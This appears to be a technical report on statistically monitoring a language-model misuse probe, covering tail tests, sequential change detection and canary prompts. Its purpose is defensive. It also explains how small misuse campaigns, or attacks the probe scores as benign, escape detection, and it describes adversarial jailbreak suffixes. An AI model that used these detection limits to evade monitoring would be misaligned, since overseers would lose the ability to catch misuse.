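Tracking an upper quantile gives similar information to counting the exchanges above a fixed score. The team chooses a share of traffic, such as the top 0.05%, and records the score at which it begins. On a normal day this is the 500th-highest score, which is also the detector threshold. If the 150 extra exchanges had the same spread of scores as the usual flagged ones, the 500th-highest score would rise to the level that usually ranks about 385th, whereas chance moves the rank by only about 22 places.

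Unlike a count, quantiles show how far the tail has moved. They are easier to read as logits than as scores from 0 to 1, because many high scores may be squeezed together just below 1.

### Tests that give the tail more weight

A team that does not want to choose cut-offs can use a test that covers the whole range but allows for the smaller noise in the tails. NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes one such test as giving the tails more weight than KS does. The Anderson–Darling statistic squares the gap between the live distribution $F_n$ and the reference $F$, divides by a term proportional to the variance at that score, and averages over the distribution:

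$$A^2 = n\int \frac{(F_n-F)^2}{F(1-F)}\,dF$$

Giving the tails more weight doesn't solve the problem here, because the Anderson-Darling statistic $A^2$ still averages over the whole distribution, and only 0.05% of scores lie above the detector threshold. If the reference is treated as exact, the 150 extra flags raise $A^2$ by only about 0.16. $A^2$ averages 1 when nothing has changed, and its 5% critical value is 2.49, so the flag count would have to nearly double before the average $A^2$ reached the critical value.

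Taking the maximum instead of the average works much better. In *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012) divide the KS gap at each score by its standard deviation and take the largest result. For a million scores, their 5% limit is 3.65 standard deviations, well below the rise of 6.7 at the detector threshold. The limit is 3.44 for a thousand scores and increases very slowly with sample size, because larger samples have more places where chance can produce a large gap.

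Higher criticism is a one-sided relative of this test that searches only for an excess of unusual values. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud of 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would give 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed his idea into a test that checks many significance levels at once. Applied to probe scores, it has three steps:

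1. Give each live score a p-value, equal to the share of reference scores at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest.
3. At each position, compare the observed share $i/n$ with the expected share $p_{(i)}$, and take the largest standardized excess:

$$HC = \max_i \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(i/n-p_{(i)})}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

At the detector threshold, the expected share is 0.0005 and the observed share is 0.00065, which again gives 6.7. Higher criticism in effect counts exceedances at every cut-off in the upper tail.

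A single very high score can make the statistic large even when nothing has changed. The chance that the smallest p-value alone pushes it above a large value $t$ is then about $1/t^2$, so on about 2% of normal days one score would push it above 6.7. Donoho and Jin therefore suggest a variant that ignores p-values below $1/n$. In the running example, these belong to scores so high that fewer than one exchange a day would normally reach them.

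The formula also treats the reference distribution as exact. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapt the method to two samples by running an exact binomial test in each category and applying higher criticism to the resulting p-values. For a bin of 1,150 flagged scores from two days, the probability that at least 650 fall on the second day is about 1 in 200,000 if each flag is equally likely to fall on either day.

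The exact Berk–Jones test has the same purpose but avoids the normal approximation, which is poor where only a few scores are expected. For each ranked score, it calculates the exact probability of a value that extreme at that rank, and takes the smallest of these probabilities. For a million scores, the 5% limit for the one-sided test is about 0.0007, according to an approximate formula from Moscovich and colleagues. The probability of at least 650 flags when the mean is 500 is below one in ten billion, well below this limit.

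Which test works better depends on how many values shift and how far. In simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 values, Moscovich and colleagues found that higher criticism did best when very few values had shifted a long way, and exact Berk–Jones did best when somewhat more values had shifted less far. When many values had shifted slightly, the sum of all the values beat both. Higher criticism can also perform badly away from the tails. With 100 values and a 1% false-alarm rate, its alarm threshold is above 10, so it would miss a deviation of 5.8 standard deviations at the median. A team that adopts a tail test should therefore keep KS or PSI running to detect broad changes.

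Exact limits used to be slow to compute, but the method in *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (Moscovich, 2020) takes 0.15 seconds for 10,000 values and can handle hundreds of thousands. For a million scores, the team could simulate the limit instead.

### How small a campaign can any test detect?

Donoho and Jin study this question with a sparse-mixture model. On a normal day, all $n$ scores follow a standard normal distribution. During a campaign, a small fraction $\varepsilon$ come from a normal distribution with a higher mean $\mu$:

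$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1)+\varepsilon\,N(\mu,1)$$

They write $\varepsilon=n^{-\beta}$ and $\mu=\sqrt{2r\ln n}$, so a larger $\beta$ means a rarer attack and a larger $r$ means a bigger shift. As $n$ grows, there is a sharp boundary at

$$r^*=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\ (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

As the number of scores grows, the best possible test separates campaign days from normal days with error approaching zero if $r$ is above the boundary, while every test becomes no better than guessing if $r$ is below it. The best test requires $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ in advance, and a monitoring team doesn't know them. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without that knowledge, and so does the Berk–Jones test.

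For a million scores, the boundary works out as follows.

| Shifted exchanges per million | β | Minimum r | Minimum shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 3.1 |

Raw probe scores are unlikely to be normal, but the team can replace each score with the normal value of the same rank in the reference. The detector threshold is then at 3.29 standard deviations. Attack scores may still not be normal after this conversion. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for much more general mixtures and shows that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions.

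The table is optimistic because the theory describes the limit as $n$ grows. Ten exchanges shifted by just over 3.1 standard deviations satisfy the formula, but in the running example they would add only about four flags to the usual 500, too few to notice. Donoho and Jin's figures show the same problem. With 1,000 shifted exchanges in a million, any shift should eventually be detectable. Yet a shift of 1.2 standard deviations produces an expected excess of only about 1.6 standard deviations at the theoretically best cut-off, while higher criticism reaches about 2.3 when nothing has changed.

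The model is more useful for choosing a cut-off. For fairly small shifts, the best cut-off is near $2\mu$, well above the average attack score. Suppose 1,000 exchanges in a million have shifted by 2.04 standard deviations. A cut-off at 2.04 catches half of them, but about 21,000 ordinary exchanges also score that high, so the excess is 3.35 standard deviations. A cut-off at 4.07 catches only about 21 of the shifted exchanges, but just 23 ordinary ones score that high, so the excess rises to 4.3 standard deviations.

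According to the theory, checking only the highest score works as well as higher criticism for campaigns of up to about 30 exchanges in a million. For campaigns of between about 30 and 1,000 exchanges in a million, tests that also use more moderate cut-offs work better.

### Attacks that the probe scores as benign

All of these remedies work only if the attacks score higher than ordinary traffic. If a new method makes harmful exchanges score just like benign ones, then $\mu=0$ and the score distribution stays the same, so examining its tail more carefully won't help. This could have happened on the last hypothetical day in the first section's table, when misuse doubled from 100 to 200 exchanges but the detector still flagged only 60 of them. If the 100 new attacks all scored like benign exchanges, every statistic described so far would stay within its normal range, even though the true-positive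 rate had halved.

This is a form of concept drift, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines as a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. Here the input is the probe score and the output is whether the exchange is harmful. About 40 in a million low-scoring exchanges used to be harmful, and now about 140 in a million are.

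*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates this problem in payment fraud detection, where the true label may arrive weeks after the decision. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of a public dataset of 590,540 transactions, then monitored five later 30-day windows without using their labels. His monitors tracked PSI for the model's scores and for 52 input features, as well as the model's uncertainty. In one scenario, he relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, without altering any inputs. The recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% by the last window, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.162 to 0.008. The monitors did not detect the change in any of the five windows.

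The experiment's result was guaranteed because it changed only the labels, which none of the monitors used. It therefore doesn't show how often real fraudsters manage to leave the inputs unchanged. Relabelling fraud as legitimate also makes harm appear rarer, whereas the worry with a misuse probe is that harm becomes more common while the scores stay the same. In both cases, though, a stable score distribution does not show that detection still works. Some monitoring systems try to track missed harm directly. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system for moderating toxic text that has a separate monitor for missed harm, but notes that labels may not be immediately available in live use.

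### What the full activations could add

An attack may produce unusual activations in the language model and still get an ordinary probe score. A linear probe reduces thousands of activations to a single number, so very different activations can get the same score. The toy probe from the first section, with weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant of −1, gives a logit of 0.5 for activations of both (2, −1, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0). Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar effect in credit scoring, where two customer attributes can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged.

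Several recent systems monitor activations directly, though the two described here were not tested on misuse probes. For language models that choose between options, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) averages the final-layer activations over the input text and measures the distance from that average to the nearest examples in a reference pool. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) combine a reference set of activations with a second set and count how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. If the two sets are the same size and have the same distribution, about half should. A much higher share means that the sets have separated. They applied this method to detecting hallucinations and machine-written text.

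Such an overall count would have the same dilution problem as KS, because 150 unusual exchanges in a million would hardly change it. A better way to detect small campaigns would be to measure each exchange's distance from normal traffic and then apply exceedance counts or higher criticism to those distances.

Storing activations takes considerable space. If a layer produces 4,000 activations of two bytes each, storing one averaged set per exchange would take 8 gigabytes a day in the running example, compared with about 4 megabytes for the scores. Storing the activations for every token would take about 8 terabytes a day if exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens. Activations also carry information about what users wrote, so customers who don't let the provider keep their text may object to this too.

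False alarms would probably be a bigger problem. Testing each of the 4,000 activations at the 5% level would give about 200 false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. Stricter limits can fix that, but activations also respond to real changes unrelated to misuse, such as a new language or a new coding product.

In another scenario, Solozobov added random noise to three input features. In the first window, PSI for the scores was about 0.078, compared with 0.073 without the noise, while PSI for the features was above 12. The feature monitor had detected a real change that barely affected the scores. But the model's F1 score was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it, so anyone who investigated an alarm from the feature monitor would have found no loss of performance.

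## How do sequential tests detect a change as traffic arrives?

A monitoring team repeats its comparison every day or hour for as long as the service runs, but the error rates given so far hold for a single comparison. Sequential tests control false alarms over the whole monitoring period. They also add up weak evidence from successive hours, so they can detect a rise in flags too small to stand out in any one hour. Most of the evidence for these tests comes from theory, simulations and data unrelated to misuse probes.

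### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Even if nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on about 18 days a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is 51%.

Retesting a growing pool of data inflates the error more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. Ten unadjusted tests during a clinical trial raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The rate can reach 100% if researchers keep collecting data until the p-value falls below a fixed level, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

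McPherson's remedy was to run each of the ten tests at a significance level of 1.07%, which brings the total chance of a false alarm back to 5%. This works for a trial with a planned number of tests, but monitoring has no planned end, so the team has to decide instead how often it can accept a false alarm.

### Run length and delay

The change point is the moment when the distribution of the data changes. A procedure's average run length is the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. A higher alarm limit lengthens both, so false alarms are rarer but real changes take longer to detect.

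*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for many procedures, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. If such a procedure has an average run length of one year, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% in the first month and 63% in the first year.

The delay is also random and depends on the observations just before the change, so theorists define its average in several ways. Gary Lorden's definition takes the worst case over both the change point and the earlier observations. Pollak's definition, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, averages over the earlier observations, given that no false alarm has occurred.

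### From the log-likelihood ratio to CUSUM

The detector in the running example flags 500 exchanges a day, or 20.8 an hour. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from this rate, λ0, to a higher rate, λ1. If flags follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of $x$ flags in an hour is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$. Dividing the probability under λ1 by the probability under λ0 cancels the factorial, and the logarithm of the result is

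$$\ell(x) = x\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$$

This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the count fits the higher rate better. For a 50% rise, λ1 is 31.25, so each flag adds 0.405 and each hour subtracts 10.42. An hour is evidence for the rise if it has 26 or more flags, and evidence against it otherwise.

If the team knew when the rise might have begun, it could simply add up the log-likelihood ratios from that hour onwards. It does not know, so it uses the largest sum over all possible starting hours. That sum has a simple update, which E. S. Page published in 1954 as the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM:

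$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\right)$$

Resetting negative values to zero discards any starting hour from which the data no longer support a rise. On normal traffic, the sum inside the brackets falls by an average of 1.97 an hour, so $S_t$ stays near zero. After a 50% rise, the sum climbs by an average of 2.25 an hour.

If the model is right, an alarm limit equal to the natural logarithm of the desired average run length is always high enough. For one false alarm a year, or one every 8,760 hours, the limit is ln 8,760 = 9.08.

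The table below applies CUSUM to six invented hourly counts that start to rise in hour 3. The next section explains the last two columns.

| Hour | Flags | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 0.2 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 19 | 0 | 0.1 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.75 | 6.2 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 4.71 | 140 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 28 | 5.65 | 358 | 25.3 |
| 6 | 35 | 9.42 | 15,700 | 27.2 |

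CUSUM passes its limit in hour 6, although none of these counts is extraordinary.

A second CUSUM can detect falls in the flag rate. If it is set to detect a halving, each flag subtracts 0.69 from the sum and each hour adds 10.42. A single hour without flags would then trigger an alarm, whereas the KS test in the previous section could not detect a complete stop in flagging.

### Other ways to use past hours

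The Shewhart chart, which dates from early industrial quality control, compares each hour's flag count with a fixed limit and ignores earlier hours. With a limit of 40 flags, it would give a false alarm about once every 11 months in the running example and would not have detected the rise in the table.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all possible starting hours, where CUSUM keeps only the best one. It uses the likelihood ratio itself, without the logarithm:

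$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell(x_t)}$$

The alarm limit is the desired average run length, here 8,760. The procedure also gives an alarm in hour 6 and in practice behaves much like CUSUM.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, can smooth hourly counts just as Anthropic's probe smooths logits across tokens:

$$Z_t=w\,x_t+(1-w)Z_{t-1}$$

The table uses $w=0.2$ and starts the average at the normal rate. By hour 6 the average is 4.2 of its own standard deviations above that rate. Xie and colleagues point out that the EWMA needs no prior knowledge of the distributions, but setting its alarm limit requires knowing how much normal counts vary. The EWMA can also fall below normal during a quiet spell, and must then recover before it can reach the limit. CUSUM has less to recover because it never falls below zero.

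ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own reference window. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007 for data streams with values between 0 and 1. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the oldest data. In its basic form, the limit is

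$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, $n$ is their total, and δ bounds the chance of a false alarm at each check.

This limit suits common events better than rare ones. With δ at 5% and a million exchanges in each part, it is 0.43 percentage points, so the flag rate would have to rise nearly tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.48%. A refined version accounts for the data's variance and could detect a rise of nearly 50% between the same two days. ADWIN's guarantee covers each check separately, so it does not directly set an average run length. Dropping old data keeps the reference current, but if a campaign continues after the alarm, its data becomes part of the new reference.

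### How long would a campaign go unnoticed?

After a change, CUSUM has to climb from near zero to about the logarithm of the average run length. Its average climb per hour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ of the new distribution from the old one, which for Poisson counts is

$$D=\lambda_1\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$$

The first-order approximation to the delay is therefore

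$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}$$

For a 50% rise, $D$ is 2.25 per hour, so the delay is 9.08/2.25, or about 4 hours. The next table gives the delay for other rises, with CUSUM tuned to the true size of each rise, and compares CUSUM with the Shewhart limit of 40 flags.

| Rise in flags | Flags an hour | Divergence per hour | CUSUM delay | Shewhart delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
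| 10% | 22.9 | 0.10 | 90 hours | 54 days |
| 30% | 27.1 | 0.86 | 11 hours | 3.5 days |
| 50% | 31.3 | 2.25 | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| 100% | 41.7 | 8.05 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

Accumulating evidence helps most with small rises. If the flag rate doubles, one or two hours of data are enough for either method.

Reducing false alarms adds little delay to detection, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the average run length. Going from one false alarm a year to one every ten years adds about an hour to the delay in detecting a 50% rise and 23 hours for a 10% rise.

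A limit of 9.08 guarantees an average run length of at least a year, but the approximation behind it is rough. A finer calculation, which accounts for the statistic overshooting its limit, gives about 5 years for the CUSUM tuned to a 50% rise and 17 years for the one tuned to 10%. Lowering each limit until the average run length was exactly one year would leave the detection delay near 4 hours for the larger rise but cut it from 90 hours to nearly 60 for the smaller one.

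The team must also choose λ1 in advance, which is a bigger practical difficulty. A CUSUM tuned to a 50% rise tends to climb only when flags exceed 25.7 an hour, 23% above normal. If the true rise is only 10%, the statistic still tends to fall, and an alarm would typically take weeks. A CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise would detect a 50% rise in about 10 hours instead of 4. The team could run both, or use a method that averages over many possible values of λ1 or picks the best-fitting one. Xie and colleagues note that these methods generally lack a simple recursive update, so software often limits them to a recent window of data.

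### In what sense is CUSUM optimal?

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case average delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as the required average run length grows. According to the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he built change detectors out of one-sided hypothesis tests in his proof. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by showing that CUSUM is exactly optimal, so no procedure with the same average run length has a smaller worst-case delay.

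Both results assume that observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it, and that the change is sudden and permanent. A campaign that builds up over a week or stops after two hours violates the last assumption.

Lorden's definition of delay is often considered pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable history before the change. Moustakides (2008) defends it in *Sequential change detection revisited*. Pollak's definition assumes that the timing of the change is independent of earlier observations, while Lorden's allows the timing to depend on them. Such dependence is plausible for misuse, because attackers may probe the detector with a few requests and begin a campaign once some get through, and the team's earlier observations include those requests.

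The optimality also applies only to the data the team feeds into CUSUM. Hourly flag counts leave out scores below the detector threshold and how far above it the other scores lie. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves in general that reducing data this way can only make the two distributions harder to tell apart, which lengthens the shortest achievable delay.

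### Betting against the assumption that nothing has changed

CUSUM needs a model of normal data, and probe scores rarely follow a textbook distribution. Conformal methods replace each score with its rank. The conformal p-value of the newest score $s_n$ is

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i: s_i>s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i: s_i=s_n\}}{n}$$

The symbol # means "the number of", $i$ runs over all $n$ scores including the newest, and $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the earlier scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 and the newest is 0.30, one score is higher and one (the newest itself) is equal, so the p-value is $(1+\theta_n)/6$, which is between 0.17 and 0.33.

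Scores are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The p-values of exchangeable scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the score distribution. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test by betting that the p-values are not uniform. They start with a capital of 1 and, after each new p-value $p_n$, multiply it by $f(p_n)$, where $f$ is a non-negative function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. If nothing has changed, the expected capital stays at 1, so a large value is evidence of a change. The sequence of capital values is called a conformal test martingale.

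Each multiplier is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Unlike p-values, e-values of this kind can simply be multiplied as data arrive.

By Ville's inequality (1939), the capital in a fair game has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$. An alarm limit of 100 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, however often the team checks and however long monitoring runs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys with no real effects, tested after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500. The repeated testing severely inflated the false-positive rate of ordinary p-values, but the rate for a test with an anytime guarantee stayed below 5%.

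The bet has to suit the change it is meant to detect. Vovk and colleagues use bets that vary gradually with $p$, such as $f(p)=1.5-p$, which gains when scores are generally higher than before. This bet would miss 150 extra flags in a million exchanges for the same reason that KS does. A better bet for detecting them multiplies the capital by 1.3 whenever a score ranks in the top 0.05%, and by 0.99985 otherwise. On a day with 650 such scores, the capital would grow about 800-million-fold and pass 100 after five or six hours.

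On a normal day, however, the same bet would shrink the capital by a factor of about 150 million. If a campaign began after 30 quiet days, it would have to last about 27 days to bring the capital back to 1. Vovk and colleagues therefore use CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions, which measure how much the capital has grown since each earlier moment and take the maximum (CUSUM) or the sum (Shiryaev–Roberts). With these versions, an alarm limit of $c$ guarantees an average run length of at least $c$ observations before a false alarm, but it no longer limits the chance of ever giving one. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) also derives limits on how often false alarms occur.

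The delay can still be long if the bettor spreads the capital over several bets. During a quiet period, the capital shifts towards the bets that lose least on normal data, and these may be the wrong bets for detecting the coming change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart all the bets with fresh capital at every possible change point. They simulated a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and allowed a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. For the latest change points they tried, the median delay was about 350 times shorter than with the original martingale.

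They also prove that a version that learns how to score the data, but chooses from a set of bets fixed in advance, has the same first-order delay as CUSUM, which needs to know the distributions. The result assumes that observations are independent and that the change comes late enough for the method to learn what is normal. Their procedure also has at most an $m/\gamma$ chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ observations, where γ is the guaranteed average run length. This bound rules out a procedure that often raises false alarms early but still reaches the required average because a few runs are very long.

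### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the betting idea to data that need not be independent or identically distributed. Suppose the team bets one new unit of money every hour and keeps reinvesting the proceeds of all its earlier bets. If no bet is favourable while traffic is normal, the expected total after $n$ hours is at most $n$. An e-detector is any non-negative statistic with this property, which must hold even when the team decides as it goes along when to stop. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 8,760, the average run length, meaning the expected time to an alarm on normal traffic, is therefore at least 8,760 hours.

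A Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector adds up the bets, while a CUSUM e-detector keeps only the most successful one. With the same alarm threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts always raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM, so Shin and colleagues recommend it when the team cannot work out a lower threshold for CUSUM.

To bet on flags, the team can multiply each stake by $1+0.3(x-0.0005)$ after every exchange, where $x$ is 1 if the detector flags the exchange and 0 otherwise. The bet is fair or unfavourable as long as the next exchange's chance of being flagged, given everything so far, is at most 0.05%. The guarantee holds even if the flag rate varies from hour to hour below that ceiling, and the team doesn't need to model the score distribution.

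The guarantee depends on the 0.05% flag rate holding for each request given everything that has happened so far. If one user sends five similar requests and the detector flags the first, the next has a much higher than 0.05% chance of being flagged. The bets then become favourable on ordinary traffic, and the guaranteed run length no longer holds. Counting at most one flag per user per day would reduce this problem.

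Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with basketball. They defined normal performance for the Cleveland Cavaliers as an average points margin of −1 or lower, and looked for a change to an average above +1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The gap between −1 and +1 serves the same purpose as the tolerances discussed earlier for PSI and KS.

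This approach requires separate definitions of normal and changed behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) removes that requirement, so the normal and changed distributions can both be unknown members of the same broad class.

### When benign traffic is not exchangeable

Benign traffic is unlikely to be exchangeable, because it follows a weekly pattern and the mix of users undergoes lasting changes. The conformal p-values are then no longer independent and uniform, and the capital can grow without any misuse. Ville's limit on the chance of a false alarm no longer holds, nor do the guarantees on average run length and long-run false alarm frequency.

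Such alarms are technically correct because the distribution has changed. Vovk and colleagues give an example using wine-quality data that switches from white wines to red. The fastest method ignored quality and measured only how far each wine's chemical properties were from those of known white wines. Its median delay was 29 wines with their CUSUM version, while methods based on errors in predicted quality had median delays between 55 and 721. The fastest method would be a poor choice for a team that wants alarms only for misuse.

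An e-detector can tolerate harmless variation if the team includes it in the definition of normal, as with the ceiling on the flag rate above. If benign traffic exceeds the ceiling, that guarantee fails too. A higher ceiling prevents this but makes small campaigns harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also mention weighted conformal martingales, which adjust the p-values for some kinds of expected shift. A later section covers daily and weekly patterns, extra variance and the use of many charts at once, which also affect the alarm limits.

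The p-values must also compare each score with all earlier ones. If the team instead compares every score with the same fixed reference window, any chance fluctuation in that window shifts all the p-values in the same direction, so they are no longer independent. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, acknowledge this problem for their detector of new attack methods, which a later section describes.

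*Testing exchangeability* (2021) explains that the guarantee for conformal martingales also requires the decision to stop to depend on the p-values and not on the raw data. A fixed alarm limit meets this condition, but an analyst violates it by noticing odd scores on a dashboard and then deciding whether the current capital is convincing.

### CUSUM inside a single prompt or conversation

Some recent detectors for language models use the same mathematics for a different task. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) apply CUSUM to the tokens of a single prompt to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm has optimized to make a model comply with a harmful request. At each token they measure the model's uncertainty about the next one, and a lasting rise suggests that a suffix has begun.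 On LLaMA-2-7B, the method had an AUROC of 0.88, and 79.6% of its detections fell inside the suffix.

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply CUSUM to the turns of one conversation, using risk scores computed from a model's internal activations. Across three benchmarks, their full system detected attacks an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. They cite CUSUM's optimality as a reason for using it, but the optimality theorem requires independent observations and true likelihood ratios, whereas successive turns of a conversation depend on one another and the risk scores come from a trained classifier.

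In both cases, a detection flags one prompt or conversation, not a change in the service's traffic. The false-positive rate is also a more natural measure of error than average run length, because each sequence is short and the statistic restarts with the next one. Yan and colleagues report rates of 6.6% to 8.0%, which would mean at least 66,000 false flags in a million benign conversations.

Some settings can also make these scores sensitive to harmless changes in traffic. In their main experiments, Alshaalan and Rodrigues subtract nothing from the standardized uncertainty at each token, so the statistic has no steady tendency to fall on ordinary text. Its maximum therefore tends to rise with prompt length, as a probe's running maximum does, and a shift to longer benign prompts could trigger a traffic-level CUSUM.

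## How do fixed canary prompts show whether the model or the traffic has changed?

A test on live scores can detect that their distribution has changed, but not whether the cause is users' behaviour or the company's own system. To help separate the two, the monitoring team replays a canary set, a fixed list of prompts with known labels, through the model and probe at intervals. Because the prompts never change, any change in their scores must come from the model, the prompt template, the probe or the serving system.

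If live scores drift while canary scores stay the same, the traffic has probably changed, although an update could also have affected a kind of prompt missing from the canary set. If canary scores move, the system has changed, and the traffic may have changed too. To separate the two effects, the team can rescore older exchanges with the updated model and compare those scores with the new live ones. Any remaining difference comes from the traffic. The evidence on how updates move probe scores comes from offline tests of open-weight models, not from live services.

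### What to replay and what to store

A canary should take the same route as a customer's request, because a script that loads the model directly would miss a fault in the prompt template or the serving software. If an update reaches only some servers at first, the team has to send canaries to each group of servers, because an average over all of them would make the change look smaller.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt gets different replies and scores. The team can remove this variation by storing one reply with each prompt and having the model process both as fixed text. This check would miss an update that changes only how the model replies. A second run with newly written replies could catch such a change, but it would need a wider tolerance for score differences.

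Storing each canary's tokens and activations along with its score helps locate a fault. If the tokens differ from the last run, the template or the software that splits text into tokens has changed. If the tokens match but the activations differ, the model's weights or the way the servers run them has changed. If the activations match too, only the probe or the code that combines its logits can have changed the score. Storing one averaged set of activations for each of 1,000 canaries takes only about 8 megabytes.

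The team must also keep canaries out of the live statistics. Otherwise, in the running example, 500 harmful canaries a day would add about 300 flags to the usual 500 if the detector caught 60% of them.

### Paired comparison and numerical noise

The team can compare each canary's score before an update with its score afterward. This removes most of the noise, which comes from some prompts always scoring higher than others. Suppose the logits of 1,000 canaries have a standard deviation of 2. If the team compared the averages of two different sets of that size, the difference would have a standard error of 0.09. If it replays the same set, and the changes in individual logits have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average change has a standard error of 0.01.

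Pairing also makes it easier to detect a change in the flag rate. Suppose the probe flags 10 of 1,000 benign canaries before an update and 25 after it. If these were two independent sets of prompts, the rise would be 2.5 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A paired comparison shows that 15 prompts rose past the threshold and none fell below it. If the update had moved scores up and down at random, the chance of all 15 crossing in the same direction would be about 1 in 16,000.

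Canaries with stored replies avoid most of the false alarms that repeated tests on live traffic cause, because an unchanged system should give them the same scores each time.

The scores will not match exactly, however, because computers round numbers as they add them, and different hardware adds them in a different order. Shire and Kim ran the same copy of Mistral-7B on two types of graphics processor. The activations were identical at only 1 of the 17 layers they checked and differed by up to 0.156 at the others. Yet the probe's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. An alarm that required identical activations would go off whenever the company moved to new hardware. A team can find a sensible tolerance by replaying the canary set several times on each type of hardware before any update. Shire and Kim made this comparison on only one model, so their figures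 are not a general limit.

### How many canaries does a team need?

Benign canaries measure the false-positive rate and harmful ones measure the true-positive rate. The benign set has to be much larger because few benign prompts score above the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, only about ten of 1,000 benign canaries do. That count has a standard deviation of about three, so 1,000 canaries cannot reliably distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 0.5% or 1.5%.

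Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule. If $p$ is the false-positive rate and $n$ the number of benign prompts, a rough 95% interval for the measured rate extends $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on either side. Setting that width to a fraction $r$ of the rate itself gives

$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}$$

| False-positive rate | Prompts for ±50% | Prompts for ±25% | Prompts for ±10% |
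|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.05% (roughly the running example) | 32,000 | 128,000 | 800,000 |

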